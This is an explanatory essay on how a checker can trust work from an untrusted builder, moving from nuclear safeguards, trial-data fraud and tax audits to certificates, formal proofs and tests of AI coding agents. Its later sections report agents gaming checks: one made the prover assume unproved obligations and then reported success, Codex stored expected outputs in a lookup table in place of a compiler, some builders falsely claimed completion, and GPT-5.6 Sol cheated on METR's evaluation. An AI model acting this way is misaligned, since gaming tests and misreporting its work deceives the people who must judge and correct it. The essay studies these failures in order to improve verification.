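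For 2006, the IAEA concluded only that *declared* nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in the 78 countries with comprehensive agreements but no Additional Protocol in force, according to its statement as reproduced by the Acronym Institute. For a country that implements the protocol faithfully, the agency can reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* counts 72 countries with that conclusion at the end of 2020.

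Even the broader conclusion means only that inspectors found no indication of undeclared material or activities. If they visit only declared sites, finding nothing there is almost no evidence against a secret plant elsewhere. Wider searches provide better evidence, but nobody can search a whole country. Governments can also withdraw their cooperation. Iran began applying the protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021.

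### The patients behind the averages

Doctors who read a clinical trial usually see only a summary of the data. The paper might report that 50 patients took a drug, their average age was 54 and 26% felt sick afterwards. The researchers keep the spreadsheet with a row for each patient. Faking the summary takes only a few dozen plausible numbers, rather than the thousands needed to fake the spreadsheet.

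John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, had already shown that summaries can reveal fabrication. If researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups should differ in age or weight only as much as chance would produce. In 2012 he reported that one researcher's trials failed this test badly. The investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*.

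In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) assessed all 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials for which he had spreadsheets of individual patient data, and in 6 (2%) of the 373 for which he did not. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought false data had fatally flawed it, and he classified 26% of the trials with spreadsheets and 1% of the others this way.

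The comparison between 44% and 2% is unfair. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when he was already suspicious, for example because of a previous problem with the same authors or text copied from another paper. The journal then began asking for them routinely, but only from seven countries that submitted many papers. If false data was more common in the trials he asked about, he would have found more of it there even if the spreadsheets had not helped.

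His counts for the five countries that submitted the most trials give a better comparison. He had spreadsheets for 13 of their 179 trials before the change and for 99 of 115 afterwards. The table includes every trial from these countries, whether or not he saw its spreadsheet.

| Country | False data found before the change | False data found after the change |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4 of 47 (9%) | 23 of 49 (47%) |
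| South Korea | 2 of 61 (3%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| India | 1 of 27 (4%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Japan | 0 of 19 (0%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Egypt | 5 of 25 (20%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| All five | 12 of 179 (7%) | 44 of 115 (38%) |

The rate rose in all five countries, about sixfold overall. It seems unlikely that researchers in all five became much less honest in the same spring, so the spreadsheets probably account for most of the increase. Carlisle may also have become better at spotting false data, or quicker to suspect it. He was the only assessor, he knew where each trial came from, and he admits that he judged authors with a bad record more harshly.

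The older test on summaries would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data. Those 61 passed because chance would produce differences like theirs more than once in a hundred trials. About 97% of the other trials also passed, so passing multiplied the odds that a trial was free of detectable false data by less than 1.2, which is weaker evidence than a coding agent's clean report.

Having a trial's spreadsheet doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch fabrication either. The journal published one trial before Carlisle had seen its data, which filled 536 rows and 91 columns. He found copied segments when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight, in an analysis that took him more than 24 hours. He had another trial's spreadsheet all along but didn't notice the repeated sequences until the paper's fourth revision. The authors explained that a medical student had made the numbers up.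 A more careful fabricator could presumably avoid copying rows, so the true rates may be higher than the ones he found.

Carlisle used "false" to cover impossible values and wrong calculations as well as copied data, so the word does not imply fraud. The journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what he took to be honest mistakes. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that an analysis of published data can show that something is wrong with a trial, but only an investigation can establish whether error or fraud caused it.

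Readers have few other ways to identify problematic trials. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley (2024) found that these trials all came from single centres, as many honest trials do, and tended to have fewer authors. Nothing else reliably distinguished them. Of the 74 trials with false data that Carlisle followed up, 24 were later published, mostly in other journals.

For nine months from June 2023, *Anaesthesia* asked for patient data and statistical code from every trial it sent for peer review (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*). Asking everyone avoids selecting trials by suspicion or country, and gives no author reason to take the request personally.

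### Income that somebody else reports

The Volkswagen, Boeing and Iraq cases are famous because something went wrong, so neither they nor developers' complaints about coding agents can show how often self-reports fail. Carlisle did examine every trial submitted to his journal, but he examined some much more closely than others. To estimate how inaccurate self-reports are across a whole population, someone has to check people at random, as tax authorities have done.

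Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the other half. Much of a Danish tax return is pre-filled with figures from employers, banks and other third parties. The taxpayer adds anything nobody else has reported, such as earnings from self-employment.

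In the working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the evasion rate is 0.3% for income that third parties report and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. Third parties report 95% of all income, so overall evasion comes to roughly 2%:

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 2.1%

On these figures, the 5% of income that taxpayers report themselves accounts for almost nine-tenths of the evasion.

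The second stage of the experiment supports the idea that opportunity matters, even though people who dislike rules may be more likely to become self-employed. In the following year, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves but had no detectable effect on the income that third parties reported. If taxpayers had been hiding much of their wages, the threat should have raised reported wages too.

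The American figures show the same pattern. In *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that taxpayers misreported 1% of wages and 55% of the income of non-farm sole proprietors (people who run their own businesses). Employers report wages and also deduct tax before paying workers, so reporting alone doesn't explain the 1%. The 55% isn't directly comparable with the Danish 37%, because the IRS adds an allowance for income that its auditors probably missed, while the Danish figure counts only what auditors found.

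These percentages translate into a lot of money. For 2022 the IRS projected that taxpayers would fail to pay $696 billion on time, about 15% of what they owed. Individuals who understated their income tax accounted for $381 billion of this. Of that amount, $179 billion came from income that third parties barely report or don't report at all, including $117 billion from sole proprietors, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. (The $606 billion in the title is what remains unpaid after late payments and enforcement.)

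The $179 billion is the closest available estimate of what self-reporting costs, but more third-party reporting would not recover all of it. A plumber who takes cash from householders has no employer to report his earnings, and asking every householder to do it would be a nuisance. Some of the shortfall comes from honest mistakes. *Tax Fraud* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimates that fraud costs between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. The head of the IRS objects that the GAO defined fraud too broadly, according to Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*.

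The 2022 figures are also projections, which assume that people still behaved as IRS audits for 2014 to 2016 had found. The IRS had planned to publish an estimate for 2023 in the autumn of 2025 but had not done so by September 2026, according to *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026). Critics suspect that the agency is hiding bad news, while its head has said he would rather focus on what he calls the "addressable" tax gap. Taxpayers depend on the agency's own report to learn how well it collects tax.

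## How can a checker accept work from a builder it does not trust?

Tax authorities can check wages because employers report them separately, but most work has no third party who saw it happen. Even then, a small, well-understood checker doesn't have to rely on the word of a complicated or dishonest builder if the builder must supply evidence that the checker can judge.

The factors of a number are such evidence already. For an answer such as "this is impossible", somebody has to design it.

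### Certifying algorithms

A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with every answer (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, *Certifying Algorithms*, 2010). A separate checker examines the user's input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves that the answer is right for that input.

Suppose a teacher wants to split some children into two teams so that no two who quarrel are on the same team. Ana quarrels with Ben, Ben with Cleo, Cleo with Dan, and Dan with Ana. A program answers that a split exists and gives one as the certificate: Ana and Cleo on the red team, Ben and Dan on the blue team. The teacher goes through the four quarrels and confirms that each is between a red child and a blue one. (Mathematicians would draw the children as points and the quarrels as lines, and call the split a two-colouring of a graph.)

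Now suppose Dan and Ana make up, and a new pupil, Eve, quarrels with both of them. The program reports that no split exists. With only that answer, the teacher would have to try every possible split herself to check it. There are 16 for five children and more than 500 million for a class of thirty.

The certificate for "no" is a loop of quarrels from Ana to Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eve and back to Ana. If Ana is red, Ben must be blue, Cleo red, Dan blue and Eve red, but Eve and Ana quarrel, so they can't both be red. The same conflict arises if Ana is blue. Any loop with an odd number of quarrels rules out a split in this way, so the teacher only has to check that the loop closes, that its length is odd and that its quarrels are real.

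The program finds the loop with little extra work. It puts Ana on red and her rivals Ben and Eve on blue, noting that they got their colour from her. It then puts Ben's rival Cleo and Eve's rival Dan on red, noting that they got their colours from Ben and Eve. When it goes through the list of quarrels, it finds that Cleo and Dan are rivals and both red. It follows its notes from Cleo through Ben to Ana, and from Dan through Eve to Ana, then joins the two trails with the quarrel between Cleo and Dan. Two children of the same colour are either both an even number of steps from Ana or both an odd number, so the two trails have an even total length. The quarrel between Cleo and Dan adds one step, which makes the loop's length odd.

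The teacher doesn't need to know any of this, or the theorem that an odd loop of quarrels exists whenever no split does, because soundness depends only on the argument about alternating colours. The theorem matters for completeness, since it guarantees that a program can always find a certificate for a correct "no".

Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher adopted certificates after a bug in LEDA, their software library. In 1991 they added a program that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that the program had rejected, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They took several days to find the mistake. Users had trusted the program partly because its underlying method was well known to be correct, but the code did not follow the method.

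The program already supplied a layout with every "yes", but it gave no evidence for a "no", so the false "no" went undetected. Mehlhorn and Näher changed the program so that when it rejects a network, it also identifies within that network one of two small patterns that cannot be drawn without a crossing.

One of these patterns is five points with a line between every pair, which makes ten lines. Any flat drawing of a connected network satisfies

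points + regions = lines + 2

where the area outside the drawing counts as a region. The pattern would therefore need seven regions. But each region has at least three lines around it, and each line borders at most two regions, so ten lines can surround at most six (20 ÷ 3, rounded down). The first version with certificates was much slower on large networks than the old program, and Mehlhorn and Näher took some time to develop one that was equally fast.

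For other problems, the builder can produce a certificate with little extra work. Suppose a builder claims that 97 is the largest whole number that divides both 8,051 and 8,633. The checker can confirm by division that 97 goes into them 83 and 89 times, but this does not rule out a larger common divisor. The builder can rule one out by supplying the multipliers 14 and 15, because 14 × 8,633 − 15 × 8,051 = 97. Any number that divides both 8,633 and 8,051 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 97 and cannot be larger than 97. A slight extension of Euclid's method for finding the divisor also produces the multipliers.

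*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes a certificate for sorting. A checker can easily see whether a list is in order, but not whether it contains the same numbers as the input. For example, 3, 3, 7 is in order but is the wrong output for the input 7, 3, 5. The program must therefore also report each number's position in the input. For the correct output 3, 5, 7, the certificate is 2, 3, 1, because 3 was second in the input, 5 was third and 7 was first. The checker confirms that each position holds the right number and that no position appears twice. The false output fails because both of its 3s would have to come from position 2. The same checker works for every sorting program because it depends only on what sorting means.

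McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but for many problems nobody has found a suitable certificate. They prove that any deterministic program can produce a certificate of some kind without becoming much slower. But their construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which the customer usually lacks. A rejection can also be hard to interpret, because the answer may be right and only the certificate wrong.

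### Proving that no solution exists

A *SAT solver* is a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no conditions all at once. Security analysts use solvers to search for attacks, and they hope for the answer "unsatisfiable", which can mean that no attack path exists. Anyone can check a solution by filling in the values, but an analyst can't check "unsatisfiable" from the answer alone.

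Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, works through a certificate for four conditions on two variables, *x* and *y*:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

Here it is easy to try all four combinations of true and false and see that each breaks a condition. With 100 variables there would be more than 10³⁰ combinations, so the solver instead derives new conditions from the old ones until it reaches a contradiction. Each step comes with a *hint*, which lists the earlier conditions to use, in order.

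Step 5 is the new condition "*x*", with the hint 1, 2. The checker supposes that *x* is false. Condition 1 then forces *y* to be true and condition 2 forces it to be false, so *x* has to be true. Step 6 is the contradiction, with the hint 5, 3, 4. Condition 5 makes *x* true and condition 3 then makes *y* true, but condition 4 forbids both being true, so no solution exists.

On a large problem, a solver may try millions of dead ends before it finds a proof. The checker follows the hints instead of searching, which keeps it small enough for someone to prove it correct. A wrong hint can't get a false claim accepted. If the hint for step 5 were 1, 3, the checker would again conclude that *y* is true, but condition 3 would then hold, so the checker would find no contradiction and reject the step.

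Proofs of this kind can be extremely long. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* explains that no format can guarantee reasonably short ones unless two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are the same, and most experts believe they are different. Philipp also requires certificates from solvers for richer kinds of conditions, and checks them with programs that AI agents wrote and formal tools verified.

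### Proof-carrying code

The certificates for sorting and team-splitting each cover a single answer, while the certificate in *proof-carrying code* covers everything a program might do whenever it runs.

Faulty code in the *kernel*, the core of an operating system, can crash the machine or expose other users' data. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) describe a method for letting applications add code to the kernel without anyone having to trust whoever supplied it. They tested the method on packet filters, short routines that check whether each message arriving from the network should go to a particular application.

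The kernel's designers begin by publishing a safety policy. A packet filter may read only the message and a small scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. It must leave certain processor registers unchanged, and it may jump only forward, so it cannot loop forever.

The programmer who writes a filter uses a tool that turns the code and the policy into a logical statement. If the statement is true, the code obeys the policy on every possible message. A theorem prover finds a proof, and the programmer sends it along with the code. When the code arrives, the kernel works out the statement for itself and checks that the proof establishes it.

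Some of these proofs are easy. A filter that reads the byte at position 12 stays within the message because every message has at least 64 bytes. One of Necula and Lee's filters calculates the position from a number inside the message, which a sender could set to anything, so the proof has to show that the filter never reads past the end of the message.

If an attacker alters the code or the proof on the way to the kernel, the check fails unless the altered code still obeys the policy, in which case it cannot harm the kernel. The kernel therefore needs no signature or other evidence of who wrote the filter.

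Necula and Lee's prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. The kernel checked each proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds, then ran the filter without further checks. The filters ran faster than those made with rival methods, some of which check safety every time the code runs.

The experiment covered only four small filters, and Necula and Lee considered generating proofs to be the main practical difficulty. The policy protects only the kernel, so a filter that throws away every message still satisfies it. The application's owner needs another way to check whether the filter works.

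### Proof kernels

Large mathematical proofs raise a similar problem, because the software that finds them can be far too complicated to inspect. In the early 1970s, Robin Milner and colleagues at Stanford and Edinburgh built LCF, a theorem-proving system that does not require trust in this software. Users can write programs of any complexity to search for proofs, but only a small core, the *proof kernel*, can create a theorem.

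The proof kernel contains a function for each basic rule of logic. One function takes the theorems "if A then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". If a program passes it "if A then B" and "C", the function returns an error. Milner's group designed a programming language, ML, that prevents code outside the kernel from labelling a formula as a theorem. A proof-search program with a bug may run forever or find nothing, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as the kernel and the language work correctly.

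LCF doesn't have to keep a proof once the kernel has approved its steps, so a sceptic may have to run the whole search again. A proof assistant that meets the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, writes out complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. The sceptic can write that program herself, so she doesn't have to trust the software that found the proof.

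Isabelle, the proof assistant behind Philipp's checkers, descends from LCF. Lean, which is popular with mathematicians, stores complete proofs and checks them with a small kernel.

### Freivalds's check

A checker willing to accept a small, known risk of error can sometimes do much less work, and may not need a certificate. For example, in the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product of two *matrices*, which are tables of numbers, without repeating the multiplication. Multiplying large matrices is slow, and it comes up throughout science and engineering.

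Let matrix A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A builder hands in a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), where the last number is wrong.

The checker tosses a coin twice to choose a pair of numbers, each 0 or 1. Suppose she gets (1, 1). She multiplies each row of B by the pair and adds, which gives 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15. Then she does the same with A and those two results, which gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If C were the true product, applying it to (1, 1) would give the same two numbers. C gives 41 and 94, so she rejects the claim.

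| Random pair | Apply B, then A | Apply C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

Half of the possible pairs expose this error, and a false product of any size has at most a 50% chance of passing the check. Suppose one entry of C is wrong, and the checker has tossed for every column except the one that contains it. Changing the last toss from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in that row by exactly the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero for both values of the toss, so at least one of them exposes the error.

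If the checker repeats the test with fresh tosses, a false product passes *k* rounds with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. A correct product always passes, so passing 20 rounds gives a likelihood ratio of at least a million in favor of correctness. A clean report from the coding agents that Zeng and colleagues tested had a ratio of 1.4.

Checking also takes much less computation than redoing the multiplication. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. One round of checking takes at most three million, so 20 rounds take at most 60 million, and the advantage grows with the size of the matrices.

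Casting out nines is also quick, but a cheat who knows that test can always beat it. He can't prepare for Freivalds's test, because the checker tosses her coins after he has handed in the product. If he knew she would choose (1, 0), he could put all his errors in the second column. Freivalds's test also needs exact arithmetic. Computers often round their results, so two correct calculations can differ slightly, and the checker must decide how large a difference to tolerate.

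### Interactive proofs

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff showed that a weak checker can learn more from a powerful builder by asking it questions. In their *interactive proofs*, the checker asks random questions that the builder can keep answering correctly only if the claim is true.

One of their examples uses the remainders left when square numbers are divided by 7. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave remainders of 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1. No square number leaves a remainder of 3, 5 or 6.

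Suppose a builder claims that no square leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The checker secretly picks a number from 1 to 6, say 2, and finds the remainder of its square, which is 4. Then she tosses a coin. On heads she sends the builder the 4. On tails she first multiplies it by 3 and takes the remainder again, so she sends 5 (12 − 7). The builder has to say how the coin fell. He can always tell, because squares leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4, and multiplying by 3 turns these into 3, 6 and 5, which no square leaves.

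If the builder's claim were false, he would have to guess how the coin landed. Suppose he claims that 2 never occurs, so the checker multiplies by 2 on tails. This turns 1, 2 and 4 into 2, 4 and 1. The builder sees each of the three numbers equally often on heads and on tails, so they don't help him guess. He will be right half the time, and his chance of answering all 20 questions correctly is less than one in a million.

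With a divisor of 7, the checker could list the remainders herself. But if the divisor is the product of two very large primes that only the builder knows, she generally has no fast way to answer the question alone. The builder can use the primes to answer it for her without revealing them.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also introduced *zero-knowledge* proofs, which convince a checker that a claim is true without giving her any other information. Adi Shamir later proved that short interactive proofs exist for every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result is not directly practical, because the builder may need an unrealistic amount of computing power to produce the answers.

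### Delegated computation

In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed interactive proofs for builders with ordinary computers, such as a company that sells computing time. A customer who pays the company for a long calculation wants to check the result with far less work than doing the calculation herself.

Their method relies on an earlier technique called *sum-check*. Suppose a builder claims that the values of *x* + 2*xy* + 3*y* add up to 10 across the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The claim is true, since the four values are 0, 3, 1 and 6. The exchange runs as follows.

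1. The builder adds up the cases *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 but leaves *x* open, which gives 4*x* + 3. The checker confirms that this formula gives 3 for *x* = 0 and 7 for *x* = 1, or 10 in total.
2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, say 5. The formula gives 23, so the builder now has to show that the cases with *x* = 5 add up to 23. Leaving *y* open, he sends 5 + 13*y*. She confirms that this gives 5 and 18, or 23 in total.
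3. The checker picks a random value for *y*, say 4, for which the second formula gives 57. She puts *x* = 5 and *y* = 4 into the original expression and gets 5 + 40 + 12 = 57, so she accepts.

Suppose the builder claims that the total is 11. The true formula, 4*x* + 3, adds up to 10, so in the first step he has to send a different one, such as 5*x* + 3. The checker accepts only formulas for straight lines, and two different straight lines cross at most once. These two cross at *x* = 0. If she picks 5, the builder has to defend a total of 28 when the truth is 23, which requires another false formula. In the last step she evaluates the expression herself and catches him, unless one of her random picks landed on a crossing. If she makes each pick from a million values, his chance of escaping is at most two in a million.

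The checker could add up four cases without help. With 30 variables there would be more than a billion cases, but the exchange would take only 30 rounds.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum divide a long calculation into layers, each of which uses only the results of the layer before. The builder and checker use sum-check to turn a claim about the final result into a claim about a random combination of the results one layer down. They repeat this until the claim is about the original input, which the checker has. The checker's work grows with the number of layers but hardly at all with the number of steps in each. The method is therefore more useful when many steps can run side by side than when each step has to wait for the previous one.

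Later systems, such as SNARKs and STARKs, replace the conversation with a single message. They can also hide parts of the calculation, so a company can prove that it ran an algorithm correctly while keeping some details secret. All of these proofs show only that the builder ran the agreed program on the agreed input. If the program has a bug, the checker will accept the wrong answer it produces.

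### AI agents write the code and a prover judges it

Formal proof has long required too much work for most software. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives the example of a 1,000-line compiler component whose proof took 10,000 lines and more than a year of expert work. AI agents may be able to do much of this work, and a prover can check their proofs, so no one has to trust the agents.

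In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language made for formal proof. The software included encryption, secure internet connections and a chat program. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the specifications, but wrote no code or proofs for the modules the agents built.

A tool called GNATprove turned each piece of code into *proof obligations*, such as showing that a calculation never reads past the end of a list, and tried to prove them. When a proof failed, the agent received the error message and tried again.

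GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations, covering 77,700 lines of code. One human-written component accounted for 5,039 of the obligations, so about nine-tenths concerned the agents' work.

The number of obligations doesn't show how much they establish. For standard hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key-exchange method, GNATprove proved that the code computes the function in the specification. For the post-quantum encryption schemes and the communication protocols, it proved only that the code avoids certain run-time errors, such as reading outside its memory. Philipp relied on other tests to check whether that code worked correctly.

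Those tests were necessary. In a program for connecting securely to another computer, the agent put two fields in the wrong order when it derived the encryption keys. GNATprove proved every obligation anyway, because nobody had specified the order. The mistake appeared when the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independently written program.

An agent also tried to get around the prover. When it couldn't prove some obligations in an encryption scheme, it added statements that made GNATprove assume them without proof, and then reported success. A human reviewer caught this, and the agents' instructions now forbid it. Later an agent excluded code from proof in many places. This is sometimes legitimate, for example in code that uses the network, so Philipp couldn't ban it outright and left human reviewers to judge it.

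Philipp switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 during the project, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality. This is what one would expect if the prover sets the standard, but it is one person's impression, not a controlled comparison. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, while a similar version took a junior developer about six weeks. He puts the cost saving at 20 to 40 times but calls the comparison illustrative.

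GNATprove relies on large solvers, so it is not itself a small checker. Those solvers can give wrong answers, which is why, in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp calls for them to produce certificates.

Philipp abandoned only one project, an attempt to have an agent prove within hours that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. A prover can reject an incorrect proof, but he had no way to check progress towards a correct one.

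### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of mathematical results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

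If a result has a complete Lean proof, a mathematician can rely on Lean's kernel to check the argument. She still has to read the formal statement and its definitions to check that they express the theorem in the manuscript, and confirm that the proof assumes no extra axioms. Reading a statement usually takes much less time than reading a proof. She also has to judge whether the result is new or important, because the kernel checks only the logic.

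For a result without a Lean proof, a checker has to follow the argument step by step or trust somebody who has. OpenAI warned that some of its AI-generated math results could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A company representative said about half of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

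OpenAI had set a higher standard for a smaller release. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model formalised every argument in Lean. Formalisation need not add much work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's statement that its model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Formalisation may be harder in fields where nobody has yet written the basic definitions in Lean, which could explain some of the gaps in the October release.

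The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. Lean's kernel would reject such an argument at the step where the wrong sign matters, but a human reader can easily miss the error. In June, mathematicians had already warned in the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics of the risk that a convincing proof contains an almost invisible error, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

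Fakti reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. The withdrawals are strong evidence that something was wrong with those three manuscripts, since the company had good reason to keep them, but they are much weaker evidence about the remaining 719. Calculating an error rate from the 17 corrections would require knowing how many manuscripts the audit covered and how closely it checked them.

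Independent checks will take longer. The mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the results, International Business Times reports. Melissa Lee writes in *The Conversation* that a senior colleague tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a referee, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). Other mathematicians can still rely on the theorem in a manuscript like that if it has a Lean proof, even if they learn little from the argument, but otherwise they have little more than the builder's word that the theorem is true.

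## What evidence counts when correctness cannot be proved?

A mathematician may be able to prove a theorem in Lean, but nobody can prove that a web-page layout engine does what its customer wanted or that officials counted ten million ballots correctly. Anyone checking such work has to rely on evidence that makes an error unlikely, and can judge each piece by asking whether the builder could have produced it if the work were wrong.

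The strength of a passed test as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which good work passes divided by the rate at which bad work passes. Suppose good work passes 95% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is good by 1.9 if bad work passes half the time, and by 95 if bad work passes only 1% of the time. The pass rate for good work can only rise from 95% to 100%, so nearly all the improvement in the test has to come from making it harder for bad work to pass.

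### Held-out tests

Programmers often give a coding agent a set of tests and let it revise its code until the code passes. These visible tests help the agent understand what the customer wants, but it can pass them without meeting the rest of the specification. That is much harder to do with a *held-out test*, which the builder cannot see or change while doing the work.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on 30 programming jobs, ranging from a 1,500-line program that reads a common data format to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. The visible tests exercised one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests checked separately whether it could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test might require all three in one query. The specification covered these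 combinations, and for every job a reference program passed both sets of tests.

Agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests in most settings, but their held-out scores varied widely. In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

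Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept the version with the highest score on the visible tests, which was the table. A customer who saw only those scores would also have chosen the table.

Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between the two scores "reward hacking". That term is a little unfair, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. Whatever the cause, the database fails on the queries the customer needs.

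Showing the agent harder tests gave mixed results. The average gap on the database job fell from 35 points to 9, the gap on the compiler job rose by 25 points, and the gaps on several other jobs barely changed. The customer also has to write a new held-out test to replace each one the agent can see. No finite set of tests covers every use, so a program that passes them all may still be wrong.

### Agents that build agents

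Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. For a new agent, the builder received a written requirement and two example cases. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six cases the builder had never seen.

Five models each attempted ten such jobs. In 11 of the 50 runs, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples by the end of development, but those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One builder had written the two examples into its program.

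Two examples illustrate only a small part of a requirement, so some of that gap reflects unfinished work. Five other jobs, in which the builder had to improve an existing agent, give a cleaner comparison because the visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. The builders' chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. If the improvements had been general, the two gains should have been similar.

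Hiding all the examples would not solve the problem. On the translation job, a builder scored zero in all three attempts without examples and averaged 34 with two examples.

Reading the code without running it gave almost no evidence of whether an agent worked, because a coding agent can write code that looks complete even when it fails. A language model graded the source code of every new agent this way. Excluding the weakest builder, agents that scored zero on the held-out cases averaged 44.2 for their code, and the others averaged 45.8.

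Wang and colleagues also compared 61 final reports with the builders' logs, files and test feedback. Nine reports conflicted with this evidence, and all nine claimed completion, although other reports admitted partial failure. Nine is a small number, but the pattern fits builders' incentive to claim success.

The study's own checking has a weakness, because the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, drafted the jobs, competed as a builder and graded the new agents. It came third of five, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself much. The low scores also don't depend mainly on its grading. Of the 270 held-out runs that Wang and colleagues traced, 157 failed before any grading, nearly always because the new agent crashed or ran out of time.

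The customer could not have learned much about a particular delivery from the builder's reputation either. In a separate set of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol did one job three times under the same conditions and scored 33, 33 and 91, so the customer has to test the version she is going to use.

### When the builder cheats on the test

Even a well-designed test is weak evidence if the builder can get round it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* defines cheating here as breaking the rules or exploiting a loophole.

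A pass obtained by cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways, according to R&D World.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

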